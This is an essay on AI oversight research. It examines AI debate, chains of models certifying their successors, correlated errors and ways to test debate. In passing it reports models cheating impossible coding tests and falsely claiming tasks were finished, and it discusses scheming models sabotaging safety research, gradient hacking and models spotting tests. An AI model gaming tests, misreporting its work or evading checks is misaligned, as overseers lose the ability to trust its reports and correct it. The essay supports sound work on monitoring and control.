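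Most of these debates also had no judge and no rule for when to stop. Conjecture's discussion ended when time ran out, and nobody had to say who had the better case. A judge would have produced a verdict, but rules can end a debate without removing the reasons for the disagreement. The tournament had deadlines and rewards, and they didn't bring participants closer to agreement.

### What carries over to AI debate

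AI debaters would avoid some of these problems. Two copies of one model start with the same knowledge, and neither has a career to protect. They can read every earlier exchange, define their terms and continue until they have addressed all the open questions that Christiano and Alfour had to drop. A debater that ignored the breeding analogy would also risk losing, because its opponent could keep pointing out that it hadn't answered.

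More time may help less than it seems. The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on their project, and their median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Long debates are useful when people are still looking for the crux of their disagreement, but much less useful once they have found it and lack the evidence to settle it. The person judging an AI debate also has limited time, no matter how long the debaters can continue.

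Training AI debaters to win could remove some of the habits that helped in the human debates. Alfour and Christiano made progress by restating each other's views, asking what a term meant and conceding points. An AI rewarded only for victory has a reason to make its own case clear to the judge, but less reason to improve its opponent's case or admit that its favourite method won't help. It might gain from keeping a dispute confused if confusion favours its side. Developers could ask the debaters to agree on a list of cruxes before competing, and reward them separately for the quality of the list, though someone would have to judge it.

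Because the debaters share a model, differences in starting assumptions would matter less between them, but the verdict could still depend on the judge's own assumptions. If the sceptics and the concerned experts had each judged a debate about deploying a dangerous AI, most would probably have kept their original views.

AIs may also be better than people at changing minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which personalised conversations with an AI substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. The paper finds the same effect when people think they are talking to a human. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their opponent was an AI had about 37% higher odds of greater agreement with its position. This is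 only a correlation, and people who had been persuaded may have been more inclined to guess that their opponent was an AI.

The record of human debates may understate how far AI debaters could move a judge. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case, however, because plenty of evidence against them already exists and the AI only has to find the relevant parts. In a dispute about whether a research agenda will work on future systems, a persuasive AI could move the judge just as far without such evidence.

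### Opponents don't have to agree

A defender of debate can answer that Irving and colleagues designed it to inform a judge, not to persuade the opponent. A court can reach the right verdict even though neither lawyer changes sides. By that standard, Hanson and Yudkowsky's failure to agree matters much less than what their audience learned.

Hanson reported a vote from their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Yudkowsky's share fell from 53% to 49%, and 20 fewer people voted the second time. Either opinion shifted slightly towards Hanson or undecided listeners stopped voting, and we can't tell from the votes whether any shift was towards the truth.

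The superforecasters may be a better model of a judge. The institute had chosen most of the sceptics for their record of accurate predictions, and they spent weeks hearing the case for concern from people who believed it. One commenter argued that failing to persuade such people is an extremely strong signal that an argument isn't good enough. The commenter had studied philosophy, where arguments often convince their authors but rarely produce agreement, and thought superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake.

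If that is right, the sceptics' estimates stayed low because the process worked, since a good judge shouldn't be persuaded by a bad argument, however long the debate. But the superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, so they may have been too slow to accept that the future would differ from the past. The forecasts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. People will know much more by 2030, when most of the collaboration's questions resolve, but a company deciding about its next model may have only a few months.

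## Do errors build up when each AI generation certifies the next?

The company will soon have to decide about the next model too, using research that its newest model helped produce. In the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Agent N helps write the overall safety assessment for Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. So at each step, people have to estimate both whether the next agent is scheming and whether they will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

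Bowkis and colleagues study the case where agents that aren't scheming produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices. They set aside two other problems. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or people and agents could fail to find a way to align the next model, though they would at least know that they had failed.

### Tasks that people judge badly

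Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criterion for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise buses reliably, so their ratings make a good training signal.

They think many research tasks are like this, because whole fields have made bad judgements for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing their ideas. Hypotheses in psychology are harder to test, and the field corrects its errors less well. Developers may not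 get the same chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment.

For a safety assessment, the most important of these tasks are interpreting the measurements and combining them. As with the lie detector, someone has to judge how much we can learn about the model the company wants to deploy from proxies such as honesty tests or experiments on small models.

Developers could train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill transfers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest. Both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Developers also can't measure how well the skill transferred unless they can already judge the harder task.

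### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they are more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistakes.
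- Agents produce far more research, which gives reviewers less time for each paper and more evidence to combine.
- Methods for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

An agent might make a strange mistake, such as saving a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer might not check file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could give a test away in ways that no human reviewer would think of checking.

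Current models produce misleading work. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished such tasks. Testers can catch these failures fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible, but researchers who ask an agent for a new alignment method don't know whether one exists.

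There is also evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for individually accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If this continues, later agents in the chain will be better researchers but less independent checkers of one another. Both studies used questions with known answers, though, and the pattern could differ for research judgements.

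Using models from different developers helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 open models from five families. The tests included small detectors that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the detectors' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, both will miss 9.8% of them at the higher correlation, 8.2% at the lower one, and 4% if their errors are independent.

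The detectors did reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 13.3% when the models simply answered to 9.1%. This was because the detectors were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, so reading a model's internal activity doesn't by itself provide an independent check.

### How correct papers can add up to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. The papers may all be correct, but they could share an assumption that nobody has noticed. The assumption might be that a model acts out one of the many characters it learned from its training data, and that its behaviour in tests shows which one.

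Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Each paper reports one test, which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. Agent N+1 passes all ten. If people started from even odds and the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming is now

(1/2)^10 / (1 + (1/2)^10) = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%

But say there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every model passes every test. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability

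0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.201

and the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

The risk is about 170 times higher than it seemed, even though every paper reported its result correctly. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. After a hundred passes the probability would still be 16.7%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption.

Tests that depend on different assumptions help much more. The table shows the result of ten passes when each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being false.

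| How the ten tests depend on assumptions | Probability of scheming after ten passes |
|---|---|
| All ten share one assumption | 16.7% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption | 4.8% |
| Five groups of two, each with its own assumption | 1.0% |
| Each test has its own assumption | 0.6% |

To use this, a developer has to know which papers share an assumption. Sometimes this is easy, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Other shared assumptions come from the agents' training or from biases that the human reviewers have in common, perhaps without anyone knowing.

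Comparing papers two at a time isn't enough either, because errors can be correlated across three papers without being correlated in any pair. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities for three papers: only the first is wrong, only the second is, only the third is, or all three are. Each paper then has a 50% chance of being wrong, and any two are both wrong 25% of the time, just as they would be if errors were independent. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, when independence would make it 12.5%.

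Connections can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't influence its own training to protect its goals, an ability researchers call gradient hacking. If Agent N+1 learned to do this, all those papers would fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where some experts draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. An agent could also pick out a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but then people would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter most.

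### Why debate doesn't handle this yet

As in the lie-detector debate, a critic may find nothing to refute in any of the ten papers, because the mistake is in inferring a 0.1% risk from their results. Bowkis and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how debate usually treats a claim, as a deduction that is true if all its parts are true. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on how they are connected.

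A critic could still attack that step by naming the shared assumption. The judge would then have to estimate the probability that the assumption is false. An estimate of 20% gives a risk of 17%, 2% gives about 2%, and 0.2% gives about 0.3%. The decision to deploy could depend almost entirely on her estimate, and the ten papers can't help her make it, because a scheming model would pass every test if the assumption were false.

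The critic also has to think of the assumption. A copy of the model that wrote the papers may take the same things for granted. A critic from another developer would be somewhat more likely to notice the assumption, but the correlations between model families suggest it would often miss the same things.

Some newer forms of debate avoid overconfidence by allowing for the worst possible correlation. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol by Li and colleagues both work for arguments in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the earlier example about drug studies, the doubt about the conclusion could be at most four times the doubt about each study, however the errors were correlated. For an argument like that to show a risk below 0.1%, each part could have at most a 0.025% chance of being wrong. Few alignment papers deserve that much confidence,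 so a developer who insisted on this standard could rarely approve a model.

### From one assessment to ten

Now consider the whole chain. If people miss a serious error in 5% of assessments, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

To keep the total at 5%, they could miss an error in only about 0.5% of assessments.

Correlated errors weaken a single assessment, but they reduce the chance that at least one assessment in the chain is wrong. If the same false assumption causes every miss, then either all ten assessments are wrong or none are, and the total risk stays at 5%. A developer may therefore lower the total risk by reusing one method for every generation, even though the evidence may be weaker each time. However, if that method is wrong, no later assessment will reveal the problem.

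This calculation also assumes that no miss is ever corrected. In practice, a later agent might discover that an earlier test was flawed, or it might build on the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent their own measures of alignment, and a hidden fault in one would affect all later research that tries to improve scores on that measure.

A simple equation includes both possibilities:

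e′ = r·e + s

Here e is the number of undetected false beliefs that one generation's alignment research relies on, and e′ is the number in the next generation. Each generation adds s new false beliefs. Each existing false belief leads, on average, to r false beliefs in the next generation. If agents correct half the old false beliefs and pass on the rest, r is 0.5. If old false beliefs cause new ones faster than agents correct the old ones, r is greater than 1.

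The number of false beliefs settles at s/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and keeps growing when r is 1 or more. The table starts with no false beliefs and adds two per generation.

| r | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 13.0 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | Grows by 2 each generation |
| 1.2 | 14.9 | 51.9 | Grows faster and faster |

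The first few generations reveal little about the long run. After five generations, a chain that will settle has 8 false beliefs and one that will grow forever has 10. Nobody could measure that difference, because people can't count false beliefs they haven't recognised. A chain that settles at 20 false beliefs could also still have far too many to be safe. The model leaves out how serious each mistake is. It does help clarify that optimists and pessimists disagree largely about whether r will fall or rise as agents become more capable.

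### The case that checking improves

Leike's plan requires people to align only the next generation of AI. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that they will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their field. He expects such a researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards at the same pace.

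Jacob Pfau, who worked on the paper with Bowkis, objected that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He added that people can't check all the fuzzy judgements separately, because agents make them in nearly everything they do, even when choosing which results to plot. Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry. But he expects a period in which agents do more and more of the work while people still review the important results and can write instructions that help the agents avoid errors people find. He also thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much.

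Leike also suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes but not a false assumption that every copy of the model shares, just as a hundred passes were hardly better than ten.

Other optimists hope that AI will improve the checks themselves. Carlsmith thinks automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving evaluation methods, including those for detecting scheming. If Christiano is right that AIs will be useful for alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous, the early generations would have time to do this work.

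Bowkis and colleagues base their model partly on AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's plan for "passing the buck" to AI. Clymer uses the phrase for the point at which AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This could happen while people are still officially in charge. For example, if agents completed 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, a person who had to approve the work would do little more than rubber-stamp it.

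Clymer asks whether handing over is safer than keeping people in charge, and says it is if two conditions hold:

- The agents are more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires.
- The agents are more trustworthy than those people, which means that they are about as safe as they appear and will stay that way until the work is done.

Clymer expects the first condition to be fairly easy to check. A company could interview the agents, watch them work for several months, or remove a year's safety research from a model's training data and see whether it can rediscover the results. The second condition is harder. His main argument for it is that agents that behave safely and aren't hiding anything will try to keep themselves and their successors safe. If at the start they do this as well as people would, he argues, they should also do so at each later step.

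Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation gives the ball a small push, and it rolls back to the middle as agents find and repair what went wrong. A hard enough push sends it over the edge. In the equation, r is below 1 while errors are small and above 1 once they are large. The first link and the size of each step are therefore especially important. Clymer says he doesn't know whether alignment works this way.

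His argument also requires agents to go wrong in different circumstances, which is the same independence that Bowkis and colleagues doubt. If the agents are all copies of one model, a single persuasive piece of philosophy could change the values of all of them, whereas people might have noticed and stopped the change. Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that handing control to AIs is no worse than keeping people in charge, which could also end badly.

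Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope, which it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs in charge can be imperfectly aligned and imperfectly wise, as long as they are good enough to make their successors better. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the AIs get a good start and have a lead of around a month over outside threats, it puts the chance that they manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%.

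That estimate depends heavily on the good start. Making later hand-offs go well is also an open-ended task whose results people can't check effectively. Redwood Research says the extra work needed to keep the hand-offs going well could be negligible, or it could take ten times as much effort as improving the AI's general capabilities. A company with competitors might not be willing to put in that much effort.

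### The case that the chain breaks

Pessimists expect checking to get harder with each generation. In an online discussion about what would happen if highly capable AI arrived soon, one participant argued that some model in the chain will be able to build its successor but not align it, because progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities and the gap widens as AIs improve. Another participant doubted that there would be a single chain and expected many branches competing for resources, which could favour the branches that devote the least to checking.

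Bowkis and colleagues also expect later research to be harder to supervise, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments and more capable models will have more ways to be misaligned that need testing. Pfau, commenting on Leike's post, raises a problem with research taste. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may learn good rules of thumb about which ideas to pursue, but be unable to explain them. The company then has to either let the agent direct the research using judgements the company can't understand, or give up much of the speed it wanted from automation.

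*Automation collapse*, by Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, challenges the idea that experiments could do the checking. It compares three ways to automate safety research. In the first, people design the safety method and AI fills in the details. In the second, AI designs the method and people check only the results of experiments. In the third, AI designs the method and people also check the AI's reasoning.

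Even if people rely on experiments alone to avoid having to follow the AI's reasoning, they need a reason to believe that the experiments would expose an unsafe method. They can work out what the AI did and why it should be safe, but that means checking its reasoning. Or they can argue that the whole arrangement of agent, tools and tests would catch any unsafe result. In that case, Irving, Korbak and Hilton say, the arrangement is itself a safety method that people designed and needs as much scrutiny as any other, which is the "collapse" in the title.

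Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers show where the argument applies. The agents invented training methods, which people judged mainly by their scores. The scores are enough to show that a method raises them, but not that it would make a much more capable model safe. That conclusion requires a reason why an unsafe method couldn't also score well, and the scores can't provide one. One commenter on *Automation collapse* compared this to Kuhn's view that what people observe depends on the theory they bring to it.

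Experiments can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent might reword a harmless prompt until it finds a version that makes a mostly aligned model misbehave. The misbehaviour would be real, but it may be poor evidence that the model would cause harm in normal use. To decide how much the misbehaviour matters, people would have to understand how the agent found the prompt.

Automation could still make research much faster, so Irving, Korbak and Hilton don't conclude that companies should avoid it. They recommend writing the safety case for the whole arrangement before starting. If that case is convincing, they would ask whether it also works for a simpler set-up. For example, instead of letting a research agent look for failures however it chooses, developers might train one model to rewrite prompts until another misbehaves. People could analyse this set-up more easily, and weaker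 models might be able to do the work.

When each AI generation certifies the next, someone would have to check that the safety case still holds each time the models change. If people wrote it once and kept reusing it, it could become an assumption shared by every result, and ten good results would then be little more evidence than one.

In June 2026, *Sequent* (Irving, Alex HT and colleagues) announced a nonprofit that tries to reduce this dependence on experiments. The organisation, now called Resolution, plans to automate much of its research but use theory to help decide which directions to pursue. It wants more confidence that alignment will succeed before anyone trains a superintelligence, and accepts that all its lines of research could fail. Pfau is also one of its founders.

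Later that month, Irving told the podcast host Tom Reed that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' plans will work, and that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a developer could watch several generations correct their predecessors' mistakes and still learn little about whether the next one will do the same.

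## How could debate be tested and supplemented where there is no answer key?

Nobody can yet check a debate's verdict on how to align an AI that hasn't been built. But researchers can test debate on questions that resemble alignment research and have known answers. They hide the answer from the judge and the debaters, then see whether the debate leads the judge to it. Carlsmith suggests several tests of this kind, and Bowkis and colleagues propose some of the same ones.

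### Non-experts scored against experts

In a "sandwiching" experiment, a non-expert supervises a model with some form of help, and experts provide the standard. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains, the measure is the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve. Suppose non-experts agree with an expert panel on 55% of proposals when they work alone and on 70% after a debate, while other experts agree with the panel on 80%. Debate has then closed 60% of the gap:

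(70 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 0.6

The non-experts would still have done better by accepting the AI's own first answer if that answer matched the panel 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that every oversight method should beat this baseline. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

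Sometimes no single expert can judge the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) has specialists say only which options are definitely wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model's wrong answer will then be the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if specialists have ruled out 10% of its answers, about 30% are wrong. The method requires one of the options to be right, but a list of research agendas may not contain a good one.

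The gap between a novice and an expert may also differ from the gap between an expert and a more capable AI. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new string theory, even if they broke the task into parts and listened to AIs debate it. He replies that an alignment MVP only has to match top experts, and experts should find a peer's work much easier to judge.

### Research that the model hasn't seen

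Finished research provides an answer that doesn't depend on expert opinion. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data and testing whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. Debate would pass if the physicists got the right answer more often with debate than with other kinds of help.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reports a test without debate, in which seven models saw only the headline claim of each of four alignment papers and were asked to propose the missing experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all 8 hidden claims of one paper but only 2 of 7 from another. The post acknowledges that the test would give no credit for a good experiment that the original researchers never ran.

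It is also hard to establish what a model has seen in training. The post first reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers, but a commenter pointed out that the paper came out two months after the model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared papers from before and after one model's training cutoff. The model scored higher on the later papers, which it couldn't have seen, but so did a comparison group of human papers. Without that group, readers could have mistaken a difference between the two sets of papers for a fact about the model.

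Experts may do poorly on this kind of test too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, groups of five experts predicted which of two ideas would work better, spending over 45 minutes on each prediction. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

### Planted flaws

Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether debate helps those people notice the mistakes. The closest large test so far used experiment designs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took designs from published machine-learning papers and had a model add one methodological flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. This produced 1,858 pairs of original and flawed designs. An AI judge had to pick the sounder design in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.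 Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

None of the paper's variations was a debate, but one gave the judge a separate review of each design, without revealing that either had been altered. This improved accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that most of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. The judges often noticed the flaw but excused it as standard practice. In such cases, an opponent would have to help the judge assess how serious the flaw was.

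Human reviewers accepted an estimated 86% of the pairs as valid. In most of the others, they agreed that the change altered the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Planted flaws in philosophical arguments would probably be even more contested. In any field, planted flaws include only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Recording which errors get through would show what reviewers miss, though neither team would notice a mistaken assumption that both shared. The test should also include sound papers, because a critic that finds fault with everything would catch every planted flaw.

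### Forecasts and simulated worlds

Debate can be tested on forecasts, because the answers become known later. Two AIs could debate whether a company's next model will cheat on more than 5% of a set of coding tasks, and the judge would give a probability before and after the debate. One common score is the squared error. If the judge goes from 60% to 80% and the event happens, the error falls from 0.16 to 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.64. The change therefore reduces the average error only if such events happen more than 70% of the time, and researchers need many questions to find out whether they do.

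Forecasting tests also have to make sure the models don't already know the outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) left a 31-day buffer after each model's assumed training cutoff and gave the models no later evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes checking very confident correct forecasts for signs of foreknowledge, such as past-tense language about events that hadn't happened yet. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) included a simulated debate among its prompts, but one model wrote both sides, so this wasn't a contest between debaters trained to win.

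Testing debate on forecasts that resolve within months may provide little evidence of how well it works for forecasts about systems several generations away. Researchers could at least compare how much debate helps on questions that resolve after one month, six months and a year. If it helps less as the delay grows, that is a reason to be wary of using it for distant predictions.

Carlsmith suggests building a small simulated civilisation, letting AIs argue about its future or about the effects of a policy, and then running it forward. Unlike history, a simulation can run many times. If a policy causes a shortage in 620 of 1,000 runs, the best forecast was about 62%, and researchers can grade the judge's probability against that figure. But because the designers wrote the rules, the simulation might not reproduce the real difficulty of alignment, which is that people may lack the right concepts.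 The designers could hide the rules from everyone involved and make the world more complicated until unaided people can't predict it, but it would still have to be simple enough for them to build.

Games with a known truth offer a simpler test. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of four such games, including the party game Mafia and a search for backdoors in code. For a given difference in skill between the overseer and the AI, debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the AI became stronger.

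### An experiment on alignment proposals

Finished research seems the best choice for a full experiment, because its results can show that the experts were wrong. Research groups would supply 120 unpublished alignment projects that already have results. Someone outside the experiment would rewrite each project as a proposal, with a claim that the results show to be true or false. One claim might be that a lie detector trained on a small model will catch at least 80% of the lies of a model ten times as large. About half the claims should be true.

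Sixty machine-learning graduate students and 60 alignment researchers, none of whom know the results, would each judge 12 proposals. They would have an hour per proposal and could search the web, because a commenter on TASTE, the benchmark of safety proposals, objected that its judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Like the participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges in this study would give an answer before seeing any arguments. They would also say which school of alignment research they find most convincing, to show whether debate helps only judges who were already inclined toward the correct answer.

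Each judge would see three proposals under each of four conditions. The total length of the AI material would be the same in the last three conditions.

| Condition | What the judge gets besides the proposal | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | Shows what judges can do unaided |
| Adviser | One AI's own opinion and its reasons | Shows whether ordinary AI help is enough |
| Two reviews | One AI's case for the claim and another's case against it | Shows whether hearing both sides is enough |
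| Debate | Shorter opening cases, then three rounds of replies | Shows whether the exchange adds anything |

The main outcome would be the squared error of the judge's final probability. The researchers would also score the AI's own probability, to see how well judges would do by deferring to it. If verdicts were independent, about 350 per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. This design gives 360, but verdicts on the same project aren't independent, so 350 is a minimum.

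Debate would fail the test if judges who used it made errors no smaller than those of judges who read two reviews, or no smaller than the AI's own. It would also fail if it helped judges when the AI was right but made them worse when the AI was wrong, since that is when they need help. The researchers should commit to these criteria in advance, then repeat the experiment with debaters trained to win. If judges then became more confident but less accurate, that would be a strong reason not to use debate in training.

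A smaller first step would be to run the same conditions on TASTE, which Baig and colleagues share with safety researchers. However, the answers in TASTE are expert preferences, and the experts may be mistaken. The larger experiment avoids this problem, but only for claims that a finished project can settle. It can't show whether debate helps people choose a strategy for superintelligence.

### Judging the process that produced the work

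If people can't judge a piece of research directly, they can look at how it was produced, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. You can check a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by looking at its authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgments combine the two. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

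Much of this depends on how an AI model generalises, meaning how it behaves on tasks that differ from its training. Suppose people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3.

Training small models as judges has had some encouraging results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, small models trained on pairs of research ideas also did well on pairs from outside language processing, where they matched or beat GPT-5. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques closed about half the gap between a small model and Claude Opus 4.8. But skill at other tasks doesn't always carry over to judging research. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lead general tests of AI agents, yet they judged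 TASTE's proposals at close to chance. Cooper and colleagues cite a METR report that found agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts, although they were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

The main objection, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, is that nobody can measure how well a skill carries over to a task nobody can judge. They don't accept models' good writing as a counterexample, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on those judgements. They see two ways forward: a theory that predicts how models generalise, or better methods for judging the hard task, such as an improved form of debate. With better judging methods, developers could use expensive debates to spot-check a model and rely on generalisation for the rest.

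Developers can also look at the model's reasoning or its internal activity. In the extreme case Carlsmith describes, this would let them tell that the model was trying its hardest to do what they wanted. That would help a lot against a schemer, which could behave well on every task people can check and badly on the others. It would help less with the failures that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a sincere model can share its judge's mistaken assumption. Visible reasoning can still show a reviewer where to look, as when the judges in *Tampered ML* named a flaw and then dismissed it. But Ebadian and colleagues warn that models can give persuasive reasons for choosing the worse design.

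### Condensing the research

Another supplement reduces how much research people have to judge. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies and is scored on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Human reviewers could then check five studies carefully instead of skimming 200.

The score can be misleading, because the second agent may know many of the conclusions already. If it predicts 70% of them without reading anything and 80% after reading the new studies, the studies have supplied only a third of what was missing:

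(80 − 70) / (100 − 70) ≈ 0.33

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found a similar problem with ordinary text. They shortened texts and tested whether a model could still answer questions that came up later. On a fact-checking dataset, one method improved accuracy by 21 points over deleting text at random, but they couldn't show that the gain came from the text the method had kept. Developers could take the same precautions by comparing each condensed version with a random selection of the same length, and by checking that the condensed version contains the evidence for each prediction.

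A high score also doesn't rule out a mistaken assumption shared by all the original papers. To expose one, developers could score the agent on experiments that nobody had run when the agent wrote the studies. The assumption would then lower the score if it led to wrong predictions about those experiments, but not if it mattered only for future models. Still, people are more likely to notice an assumption when they have time to read everything that depends on it.

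### From empirical to conceptual research

Carlsmith's larger proposal is to have AI improve the judging. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research and use huge amounts of it to test debate, study how models generalise and look for signs of scheming. They would then use the methods that worked to judge conceptual research. Anthropic has made a small start by having Claude look for better ways to supervise strong models with weak ones.

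The experiments might show that even the best forms of debate don't help much. Carlsmith accepts this possibility, and would then rely more on evidence about the process that produced the research. He also thinks automated research would be useful even if the whole plan failed, because it could produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down.

A more serious objection is that all these experiments need questions with known answers, and success on those may not carry over to questions without them. Deciding which test questions resemble conceptual research closely enough also requires conceptual judgment.

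Carlsmith replies that the gap is a matter of degree. Philosophers often agree about whether a particular objection is forceful, so researchers can test debate on narrow philosophical points. Developers can also test whether debate rules that work on easily checked problems still work on harder ones. They could choose the rules using only programming problems, then try them unchanged on planted flaws, unpublished alignment projects and year-long forecasts, which are progressively harder to check.

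If debate improved accuracy by 12 points on programming, 8 on planted flaws, 4 on unpublished projects and 0 on forecasts, a company would have little reason to trust it to judge a research strategy. A gain of about 10 points on all four would be much better evidence, but the company would still have to assume that the gain extends to research strategy.
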